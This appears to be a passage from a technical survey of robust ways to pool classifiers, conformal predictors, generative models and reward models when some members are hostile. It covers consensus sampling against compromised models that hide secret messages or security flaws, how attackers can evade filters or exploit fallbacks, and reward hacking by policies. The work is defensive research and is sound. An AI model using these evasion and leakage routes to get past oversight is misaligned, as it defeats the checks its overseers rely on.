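Here σ is the standard deviation of the members' uncorrupted probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. With 17 members, the lead must exceed 1.8σ for one attacker and 5.6σ for four. A lead cannot exceed 1, so with four attackers the theorem guarantees nothing if σ is above 0.18. The theorem also guarantees only that the pool agrees with the uncorrupted mean, which may itself be wrong. The pool's error rate under attack is at most the uncorrupted mean's error rate plus the share of inputs on which attackers can make the pool disagree with that mean.

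### Results under attack

Dhasade and colleagues tested pools of 17 classifiers, four of them hostile, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes, and on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. They divided the training data unevenly, so some members had seen few examples of some classes. They used six attacks, four of which appear in the table:

- In the inverted attack, each hostile member reverses its own scores and doubles them.
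- In the least-likely attack, the attackers give a probability of 1 to the class that the uncorrupted pool considers least likely.
- In the runner-up attack, they do the same for the pool's most likely wrong class.
- In the optimised attack, a program adjusts the false reports step by step to push the pool towards a wrong class.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent:

| Rule | No attack | Inverted | Least likely | Runner-up | Optimised |
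|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0 | 78.8 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 73.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 41.7 |
| Geometric median | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 59.6 | 39.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 60.8 | 44.9 |
| DeepSet-TM | 79.6 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 49.6 |

Which of the four simple rules works best depends on the attack. The plain mean beats the others against inverted scores, and the geometric median is no better than the mean against the optimised attack. The coordinate-wise median loses 6.4 percentage points even when nobody attacks, and 12.9 points when the data are split more unevenly. A likely reason is that the median follows the majority of members even when only a minority have learned to recognise a class.

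The trimmed mean was also less accurate under attack when the members disagreed more. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the optimised attack was 36.2 per cent with the most even split of the data, 27.2 per cent with the middle one and 16.4 per cent with the most uneven.

The server keeps a tenth of the training data to train DeepSet-TM, the researchers' own pooling rule. The rule passes every report through the same small neural network, averages the outputs and uses a second network to turn that average into class probabilities. The order of the members therefore makes no difference, which greatly reduces the number of attacks to consider. During training, a program repeatedly chooses up to f members and searches for the false reports that do the most damage. After training, a trimmed mean replaces the plain average between the two networks.

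DeepSet-TM's worst result across the six attacks beat the best simple rule's worst result by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, 20.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 22.2 points on AG-News. But it was trained against the same kind of optimised attack that is one of the six. Without that attack, its advantage falls to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on AG-News. Dhasade and colleagues also leave out the optimised attack when they compare versions of DeepSet with and without adversarial training, because including it would be unfair.

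In that comparison, the plain DeepSet rule's worst accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the most uneven split was 30.8 per cent. Adding the trimmed mean alone raised it to 55.0 per cent, adversarial training alone to 54.1, and both together to 56.7. The trimmed mean therefore provides most of the benefit without extra training, whereas adversarial training increased training time from under two minutes to about an hour and a half.

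The earlier method CoPur tries to reconstruct the uncorrupted reports before pooling them, but it works with logits. With no attackers, it classified 73.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 70.5 per cent for DeepSet-TM. Under the inverted attack, CoPur's accuracy fell almost to chance when the attackers multiplied their scores by 16, or when there were four attackers instead of one, while DeepSet-TM's remained stable.

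### Correcting hostile members from a record

A hostile member can be useful if it behaves consistently. If a classifier that chooses between cat and dog is wrong 90 per cent of the time, reversing its answers makes it right 90 per cent of the time. *SPOCC* (Albardan, Klein and Colot, 2019) uses this idea to pool members that report only a class.

One method uses a set of labelled cases to count how often each class was the true one when a member gave a particular answer. It then converts these frequencies into a score between 0 and 1 for every class, with 1 for the most likely, and combines the members' scores. With enough labelled cases, a member that guesses at random has no influence, the method corrects a member that is worse than random, and an exact copy of another member adds nothing. Attackers therefore cannot gain weight by submitting the same answers several times. The method does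 not protect against a member that answers correctly on the labelled cases and lies afterwards.

### Sets of classes with a guaranteed coverage

Sometimes it is better for a model to output several plausible classes instead of one. Conformal prediction can choose this set so that it contains the right class in, for example, 90 per cent of cases. It scores each past case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right class. If the 90 per cent quantile of these scores is 0.75, the set for a new case includes every class with a probability of at least 0.25.

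In the federated version, several members, such as hospitals, share a model but keep their past cases private. Each sends a summary of its scores, and the server estimates the quantile from all the summaries. If 40 per cent of the scores are false zeros, the 90 per cent quantile covers only (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or 83 per cent, of the genuine scores. If the false scores are as high as possible, the prediction set includes every class.

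Kang, Lin and colleagues observed both effects in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024). With 40 per cent of members hostile, coverage on five datasets fell to between 80.5 and 83.7 per cent under one attack. Under the opposite attack, the prediction sets for CIFAR-10 contained all ten classes.

Their defence, Rob-FCP, resembles Krum. Each member summarises its scores as a histogram. The server computes each histogram's average distance to its nearest neighbours, using one fewer neighbour than the number of sound members. It keeps the assumed number of sound members, choosing those with the smallest averages, and computes the quantile from their scores. On CIFAR-10, this restored coverage to 89.7 per cent under the first attack and 89.2 per cent under the second, with about 2.3 classes per set. When attackers added random noise to their scores, coverage was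 92.1 per cent with 2.6 classes per set, compared with 97.0 per cent and 3.9 classes without the filter.

Kang and colleagues also prove limits on coverage when fewer than half the members are hostile, but the sound members' disagreement again weakens the guarantee. One of the terms that loosens it is

N_h σ/(n_s(1 − τ))

N_h is the hostile members' total number of cases, n_s is the smallest number held by a sound member, and τ is the ratio of hostile to sound members. σ is the largest difference between two sound members' underlying histograms, summed over all bins. If ten members have the same number of cases and four are hostile, the term is 12σ, so a difference of only 0.01 loosens the guarantee by 12 percentage points. Measured coverage was much closer to the target than the guarantee. According to the paper, the limits approach the target as the sound members collect more cases, but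 for this term that is true only if the hostile members' number of cases does not grow at the same rate.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this line of work to retrieval-augmented generation. Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, consider members that also attack the shared model's training. In their method, each member sends only a random subset of the model's parameters in each round. If attackers add random noise without knowing which parameters they will send, sending a quarter of the parameters cuts the noise's expected sum of squares by three quarters.

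They tested the method on predictions of the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, with 20 hostile clients among 100. Without a filter, when the attackers reported zero scores, the intervals contained the outcome 87.5 per cent of the time, exactly the calculated rate. When they reported inflated scores, the intervals averaged 365 kelvins wide. Filtering restored coverage to 90.0 per cent with a width of 74 kelvins, and sending only a quarter of the parameters reduced the width to 64. The two papers use opposite names for the same attacks. Kang and colleagues call the one that lowers coverage a "coverage attack", while Lari and colleagues call it an "efficiency attack".

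Lari and colleagues also score each client by its distance to its farthest neighbours instead of its nearest. Both methods work when attackers are a small minority, but scoring by farthest neighbours can fail when they are close to half. If the five reports in the cat example were histograms, each member would be scored on two neighbours. Scoring by nearest neighbours would remove both attackers. Scoring by farthest neighbours would give the first sound member the highest score, because both of its farthest neighbours are attackers, so the filter would remove it and keep one attacker. Lari and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, since it requires fewer attackers than the number of sound members minus one.

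An attacker can also try to evade the filter by imitating the sound members. Kang and colleagues argue that a histogram similar enough to the sound members' to pass the filter can shift the quantile only slightly. They add that attackers can deviate less without being detected than they could during training, because sound members' scores under a finished model differ less from one another than their gradients do.

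On the superconductivity data, when attackers added noise to their scores, a filter with 25 histogram bins missed over a quarter of the attackers, while one with 100 bins missed about 2 or 3 per cent. Coverage was 90.7 per cent with 25 bins and 90.1 per cent with 100.

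## Sampling from several generative models when some are unsafe

The rules for pooling class probabilities need the probability of every class, but a language model has too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so it is infeasible to take the median probability of each one and rescale the results to sum to 1. Voting also fails, because two sound models almost never write the same long answer.

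Pooling can be done one fragment at a time, but errors then multiply across the answer. If a pooling rule lets an attacker raise the probability of each harmful fragment by 10 per cent, the probability of a harmful answer 100 fragments long can rise almost 14,000-fold.

For a whole answer, it is still practical to draw a sample from any of the models and then compute the probability that each model gives to it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds a pooling method from these two operations. The method is meant to prevent harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or a deliberately hidden security flaw in a program. If a sound model was about as likely as a suspect one to produce an answer, returning that answer adds little risk, whichever model it came from.

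A model's risk is the probability that its output falls in a set U of unsafe outputs. The guarantees hold for every possible U, so nobody has to specify in advance which outputs are unsafe.

### The median of the models' probabilities

Kalai and colleagues begin with a distribution that gives each output y a probability proportional to the median of the k models' probabilities:

p_med(y) = median(p₁(y), …, pₖ(y))/D

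D is the sum of the medians over all outputs. The bound on this distribution's risk depends on how far the sound models agree. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives:

Δ(S) = Σ min pᵢ(y), with the minimum over the models i in S

The overlap is 1 if the models in S are identical, and 0 if no output has a positive probability under all of them. If S is a sound majority with positive overlap, then

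p_med(U) ≤ (sum of the risks of the models in S)/Δ(S)

When a majority of the models are sound, each median lies between the lowest and highest sound probabilities. The highest is at most the sum of the sound probabilities, so the medians over U add up to at most the sum of the sound models' risks. The lowest sound probabilities add up to Δ(S), so D is at least Δ(S). Dividing the first result by the second proves the bound. For example, if three of five models are sound, those three each have a risk of one in a million, and their overlap is 0.1, the median distribution's risk is at most 30 in a million.

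Kalai and colleagues list three drawbacks: the bound requires most of the models to be safe, it depends on how much the safe models overlap even though nobody can identify them, and there is no obvious way to sample from the distribution efficiently. Rejection sampling solves the last problem when the overlap is large. With three models, one samples an output from their equal mixture, accepts it with probability equal to twice the median of the three models' probabilities divided by their sum, and tries again after each rejection. This takes 1.5/D rounds on average, where D is the median probability summed over all outputs, so it may practically never finish if the models hardly agree.

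### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling also draws and rejects outputs, but it stops after a fixed number of rounds. The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be sound, and R, the largest number of rounds. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Find the probability of y under all k models and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
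3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, go back to the first step. After R rejections, abstain, which means returning no answer.

The ratio in the third step never exceeds 1, because the smallest values cannot have a higher average than all the values together.

Suppose there are three models, with s = 2 and R = 4. Outputs a, b and c are harmless and x is unsafe. The third model is compromised and always produces x.

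| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mixture | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| c | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.095 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| x | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Abstain | | | | | | | 0.09 |

The plain mixture would produce x 34 per cent of the time. Consensus sampling also draws x in about a third of its rounds, but it accepts only 3 per cent of those draws, so it outputs x 2 per cent of the time. The compromised model's certainty about x does not raise the chance of x being output in a given round, because that model's probability counts in the denominator of the ratio and not in the numerator.

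#### Why the risk has a limit

In any one round, the chance of drawing y is its probability under the mixture, which is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels this average and leaves

A(y) = the average of the s smallest probabilities of y

There are at most R rounds, so the chance of returning y is at most R × A(y). Now take any group of s models. Its average probability for y is at least A(y), since no s values have a lower average than the s smallest. Adding this up over all the outputs in U gives

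risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the group

This holds for every group of s models, including the safest group. In the example, the limit is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and the actual risk is 0.02.

The proof does not assume a sound majority or any overlap. The rule that a pool needs more sound members than compromised ones applies to pools that must always answer, whereas this algorithm can abstain. With two models and s = 1, one sound model is enough to limit the risk. However, the other model can make the algorithm always abstain by giving probability only to outputs that the sound model never produces.

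Multiplying a risk by R is acceptable only if the risk is already tiny. Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk with the same title as the paper, gave the example of models that a user can trick into misbehaving perhaps 5 per cent of the time. A guarantee that the risk is at most ten times that, or 50 per cent, is of little use. An aligned model should almost never insert a hidden flaw or a secret message by accident, so the method is better suited to preventing those harms.

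The guarantee also requires each model to report its true probabilities. Suppose the third model always outputs x but reports a probability of 0.01 for it. All three probabilities of x are then equal, the ratio is 1, and the algorithm accepts x whenever it picks that model. Kalai and colleagues exclude such misreporting from their analysis. The pool can prevent it by sampling each output itself, one fragment at a time, from the model's next-fragment probabilities, after checking that they sum to 1.

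### How often the algorithm abstains

Let Z be the sum of A(y) over all outputs, which is the chance that a single round returns something. The algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

In the example Z is 0.455, so the probability of abstaining is 0.545⁴, or 0.088.

Compromised models can lower Z, but only to a certain point if more than half the models are sound. Only k − s models can rank above the s smallest probabilities of an output. Any k − s + 1 sound models therefore include at least one whose probability is no higher than the s-th smallest, so the s-th smallest is at least the minimum over that group. Since A(y) is at least the s-th smallest probability divided by s, Z is at least Δ/s, where Δ is the largest overlap of any k − s + 1 sound models. This gives

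probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

The two sound models in the example have an overlap of 0.90, which gives a limit of 0.55⁴, or 0.092. If their overlap were only 0.2, the limit would be 0.9ᴿ, and bringing it below 1 per cent would take 44 rounds. Even if the two sound models were identical, Z would be 0.5 if the third shared no output with them, and the algorithm would abstain one time in 16 with R = 4.

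More rounds reduce abstention but loosen the limit on risk. The exact probability of returning y is

A(y) × (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z

The factor multiplying A(y) never exceeds 1/Z, however large R is. In the example 1/Z is 2.2, so even with unlimited rounds the algorithm would return x only 2.2 per cent of the time. Extra rounds are therefore harmless when the models agree well but dangerous when they hardly agree.

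Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method offers a better worst-case trade-off between risk and abstention. Consensus sampling gives every output the same multiple of A(y), so any different method that abstains equally often must give some output a larger multiple. If that output is unsafe, and the sound models are the s models that give it the lowest probabilities, the other method's risk is a larger multiple of the sound models' risk. Another method can still do better on particular models, as in the example, where the median distribution produces x only 1.1 per cent of the time and never abstains.

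### How much a hidden message can carry

A compromised model might want to smuggle information out rather than produce one particular output. To measure how much it can send, imagine drawing R drafts in advance from the average of the sound models' distributions. Kalai and colleagues prove that the compromised models' influence on consensus sampling amounts to choosing which of these drafts it returns, or making it abstain. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so an output can leak at most

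log₂(R + 1) bits

With R = 4, this is 2.3 bits. A 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits, so it cannot fit into one output, however the attacker encodes it.

### Two small experiments

The May 2026 version of the paper adds two experiments, both with three sources and s = 2. In the first, each output is a 64-bit string. One sound source chooses every bit by a fair coin toss, and the other sets each bit to 1 with probability 0.52. The compromised source also chooses bits at random, except at m secret positions, which it fixes to spell out a message. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each combination of five message lengths and five values of R, so the 95 per cent intervals are within about 0.7 percentage points of each measured rate.

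The measured curves followed the theory. For a 16-bit message, the formulas give an abstention rate of 56 per cent with one round and 6 per cent with five, and an unsafe rate of about one in 30,000 with five rounds. Consensus sampling suppresses only outputs that sound models rarely produce, and a sound model produces a one-bit message by chance half the time. For a one-bit message, the formulas give an unsafe rate of about 70 per cent with five rounds, slightly worse than the plain mixture's 67 per cent.

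The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. Two sources sampled from it normally, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the altered pictures, which looked ordinary. The researchers then ran consensus sampling once for each of 30 prompts:

| Method | Abstained (95% interval) | Returned a hidden number (95% interval) |
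|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% (0–12) | 33% (17–53) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27) | 0% (0–12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12) | 0% (0–12) |

With only 30 prompts, the experiment cannot rule out an unsafe rate of 12 per cent. The adversary was also very simple. For each picture it assigned its own version a probability of 1, while the normal sources assigned that exact picture almost zero probability, so the algorithm was nearly certain to reject it. Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check. The two normal sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely and the test avoided the method's main difficulty. With complete overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, which all lie within the measured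 intervals.

### The origin in copyright protection

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for stopping generative models from reproducing copyrighted works. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data into two halves so that each work appears in only one of them. They train a model on each half, giving distributions q₁ and q₂, and combine them as

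p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y))/Z

where Z is the models' overlap. Whichever work one considers, at least one of the two models has never been trained on it. Partitioned training confines poisoned examples to one member in the same way. The combined distribution is the one that consensus sampling produces with k = 2 and s = 1, if one ignores the cases in which it abstains.

Suppose each of two models reproduces a different memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution they share. The linear pool would also reproduce one of the works half the time. The minimum never does, because each work has zero probability under the other model. Vyas and colleagues also propose an equally weighted logarithmic pool. It gives the same result because either model can veto an output by assigning it zero probability, which is useful here but makes logarithmic pooling dangerous in other settings.

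They call their guarantee near access-freeness. A model satisfies it with parameter k, measured in bits, if no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under a model trained without the work in question. For the minimum, this factor is at most 1/Z, which is 2 in the example. If a model trained without the work has almost no chance of reproducing it, twice that chance is still negligible.

Computing Z is impractical for long texts, so Vyas and colleagues also give a version that needs only samples and probabilities. It draws an output from a model trained on all the data and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most a chosen multiple of its probability under each of the other models. Otherwise it draws again. Kalai and colleagues mention CP-Fuse, by Abad and co-authors, as a later and more practical way to combine models for the same purpose.

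### When sound models hardly overlap

Consensus sampling is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues call this requirement a crucial limitation, and point out that language models in experiments by Vyas and colleagues overlapped very little even when they were trained with identical methods.

Small differences in style are enough to make the algorithm abstain often. Suppose two models write the same text, except that at each optional comma, one includes it with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, independently each time. Their overlap is 0.90 for one optional comma, 0.31 for 100 and 0.02 for 500. In a pool of three models where the third is compromised, an overlap of 0.02 can make the algorithm abstain 95 per cent of the time with four rounds (R = 4). Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about 190 rounds.

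Real models may do somewhat better, because a good language model tends to follow the conventions already used in the text. If both models continue the first paragraph's punctuation, later commas add little disagreement. Short or tightly specified answers, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or a person's name, also leave less room for differences in style.

Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap. A small model that is unlikely to hide messages could serve as a common reference. Larger models could give it short hints or check its finished answers, or developers could train the larger models to stay close to it. For a mathematical proof, the reference might be the small model's distribution restricted to valid proofs, even though the small model would rarely find one unaided.

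Another option is to multiply every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer, but it raises the limit on risk by the same factor and lets each output leak up to L more bits. With L = 10, the risk limit is 1,024 times as high. Kalai and colleagues argue that an attacker who does not know the sound models' distributions may be unable to exploit this. However, a compromised member that knows the other members' reports could exploit it.

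The need for overlap also conflicts with the need for independence. Copies of one model overlap completely but share every fault. Models from different developers are less likely to fail together, but they are also less likely to assign similar probabilities to the same answer.

### Answering instead of abstaining

A user who asks for a medical diagnosis or a working program gains nothing if the system abstains. But a system that always answers loses the protection that abstaining provides. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves this for the rescaled minimum that Vyas and colleagues use, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke. Suppose a user describes the ideas in a copyrighted book without quoting it. The model trained on the book always responds with its full text, and the other model produces that text with probability one in a trillion. The minimum of the two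 probabilities is one in a trillion for the book's text and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the probability of the book's text to 1.

This does not contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because Z is one in a trillion here and the theorem therefore allows copying to become a trillion times as likely. Consensus sampling with s = 1 would return the text with probability at most R in a trillion and otherwise abstain.

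Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, criticise consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when compromised models collude. Their alternative, reliable consensus sampling, always returns an answer. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, it runs the same R rounds but records the rejected outputs. If it has rejected all R, it selects the s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum.

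That last step favours the attackers, because the highest probabilities are the ones they can most easily inflate. In the example with outputs a, b, c and x, the fallback returns x if at least three of the four rejected outputs were x. This raises the total probability of x from 0.02 to at least 0.06, above consensus sampling's limit of 0.04. The preprint's own bound allows for this by adding a term:

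risk ≤ R × average risk of the sound models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe output. The preprint treats the second term as negligible for large R, but this holds only if R is much larger than 1/Z. When Z is tiny, as it can be for long texts, the algorithm uses the fallback almost every time.

An attacker can exploit this. Suppose two sound models each produce an unsafe output once in a billion times, and each assigns the other's outputs only a trillionth of the probability that the other assigns them. The attacker imitates the first model but produces only its unsafe outputs. These have an acceptance probability of about 1.5 in a billion, compared with 1.5 in a trillion for the sound models' safe outputs, so the fallback ranks the unsafe ones first. With nine rounds and s = 2, the attacker has an 86 per cent chance of supplying at least two of the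 nine candidates, in which case the fallback returns one of them. Consensus sampling would almost certainly abstain.

Cui and colleagues report much better results for their method in simulations. They took the sound models' distributions from three Qwen models responding to harmful requests, and made the compromised models' distributions by perturbing these. Their "safe rate" is the share of answers that came from sound models. It appears to count abstentions in the total, so subtraction gives the share from compromised models:

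| Setting | Consensus: sound | Consensus: compromised | Consensus: abstained | Reliable: sound | Reliable: compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half compromised | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| About half compromised | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Collusion | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The new method gives far more answers from sound models, but about twice as many from compromised ones in the first and last settings. Under collusion, most of the few answers from consensus sampling came from compromised models, which supports part of the criticism. However, the measure records only where an answer came from, not whether it was harmful. A compromised model that copied a sound one exactly would supply many of the answers without adding any risk.

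The preprint also describes a feedback rule for answers that later turn out to be unsafe. The rule excludes from similar tasks the model that gave the unsafe answer the highest probability. The models it identified were unsafe about 90 per cent of the time. The rule works only if someone recognises the answer as unsafe, so it offers little help against the undetectable harms that consensus sampling was meant to prevent. A further variant tosses a coin after R rejections to decide whether to abstain or use the fallback. Because many commercial services do not reveal probabilities, another variant uses scores that the models give to each candidate instead, though a compromised model could falsify these just as easily.

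### Repeated queries

The limits on risk and leakage apply to one response at a time. If the sound models have a risk of one in a billion and R is 10, the limit is one in 100 million for each response but about 1 per cent over a million responses. Leakage adds up faster. At 2.3 bits per response, an attacker could in principle transmit the 20-digit card number in 29 responses.

For any positive k, however small, Cohen constructs a model that satisfies near access-freeness but lets a user recover the entire training set word for word with a probability above 99 per cent. Suppose a model answers each prompt with a single coin toss that gives heads 55 per cent of the time if a certain bit of the training data is 1, and 45 per cent if it is 0. No answer is ever more than 1.1 times as likely as under a fair coin, so k is only 0.14. Yet a user who sends the same prompt 1,000 times and takes the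 majority answer has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the bit wrong. The user can recover every other bit in the same way.

Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the whole trained model, does not weaken in this way as the user sends more prompts. But it protects against memorised data, not a compromised model. Consensus sampling has no comparable guarantee over many responses, so an operator who wants to limit total leakage must cap both R and the number of responses.

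## Pooling the scores of reward models

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to improve a language model, which they call the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they repeatedly adjust the policy to produce higher-scoring responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles, in which several reward models score each response, as the most common way to estimate how uncertain the scores are.

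The pooled score influences which responses the policy produces, whereas a pooled weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Optimisation favours responses with high scores, including those that the pool overrates. Suppose all responses are equally good and a reward model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model overrates the best-scoring of 16 responses by 1.8 and the best-scoring of 12,500 by 3.9. Averaging five members with independent errors would reduce the 3.9 to 1.7. When the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. To keep the policy from changing too much, they commonly subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the original model.

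### Putting the scores on a common scale

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer response y₂ to y₁ as

1/(1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

where r is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that medians and minimums are meaningless if the members have different constants.

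For example, suppose two members each score the first response 0 and the second 1, and a third member scores them 3 and 0. The medians are 0 and 1, so the second response wins. If we add 10 to both of the first member's scores and subtract 10 from both of the second member's, the medians become 3 and 0, and the first response wins, although each member still scores the same response higher. The mean ranks the responses as before, because each constant shifts both means by the same amount. Under the minimum, a member with a low enough constant decides every comparison alone, so a hostile member could do this by scoring every response between −101 and −100.

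Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pushes the sum towards zero and barely affects the difference. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as toxicity ratings, have no free constant, so they don't need the penalty.

A hostile member may ignore any such training rule, so aligning the scores after receiving them is safer. One can subtract from each member's scores its median score over a fixed set of responses to the same prompt. Scales may differ too, and a member whose scores vary ten times as much as the others' will dominate a mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract an offset from each member's scores and divide by a scale, both learned from separate data. They warn that this does not remove offsets that differ from prompt to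 prompt.

### Minimum against median

Four rules are common for pooling the aligned scores: the mean, the median, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean. The last is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two responses, and the fifth model is compromised. Response A gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 9, and response B gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and −9. All four sound models score B higher.

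| Rule | Response A | Response B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.64 | −0.16 | A |
| Minimum | 0.9 | −9 | A |
| Variance-penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | −2.42 | −9.93 | A |
| Median | 1.1 | 2.0 | B |

The minimum protects against a member that only overrates responses. If the fifth member gave B an honest 2.0 and still gave A a 9, the mean would choose A and the minimum would choose B. But the minimum also lets one hostile member veto any response by giving it a very low score. Under the variance penalty, a very high score can also act as a veto. If the fifth member gave B a 9 instead of −9, B's pooled score would be −0.43, compared with about 2 if that member were honest.

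A compromise is to use the second-lowest score, which is 1.0 for A and 1.9 for B. More generally, if at most f members are compromised, the (f + 1)th lowest score cannot fall below the lowest sound score. With one attacker among five, the rules differ in how many sound members must also be badly wrong before the pool is:

| Rule | Sound members that must overrate a bad response | Sound members that must underrate a good one |
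|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 4 | 0 |
| Second-lowest score | 3 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

Since optimisation searches for overrated responses, there is a case for choosing a rule below the median.

### The experiments of 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. In place of human judges, a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the preference data for the smaller models and measured the true quality of the policy's responses. The five models had the same training data and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

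In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, pooling improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance-penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably reduced performance.

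The labels were flipped at random, so the flips did not bias the members towards any particular bad response. Coste and colleagues did not test a hostile member or median pooling.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose five members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds.

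The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time with a single model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. The pooling rule mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

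Reward hacking remained even when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining seeds. About 8 per cent of the assistant responses in the preference data contained lists, but this rose to roughly 50 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the median of their five scores is wrong too.

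### Why agreement can be misleading

Afrin and Shihab explain this mathematically. After setting aside constant offsets, they treat each member's score as the response's true quality plus an error. In the simplest case, the error has a part shared by all n members and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the mean's error = shared variance + own variance/n

expected disagreement = own variance × (n − 1)/n

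where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. Two panels of five show how misleading it can be:

| Panel | Shared variance | Own variance | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first panel's mean is much less accurate than the second's, but its members' scores differ only a tenth as much. A variance penalty would therefore hardly affect the first panel, even though its mean needs more correction.

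No statistic computed from the scores alone can detect an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better, so finding the error requires evidence of quality from another source.

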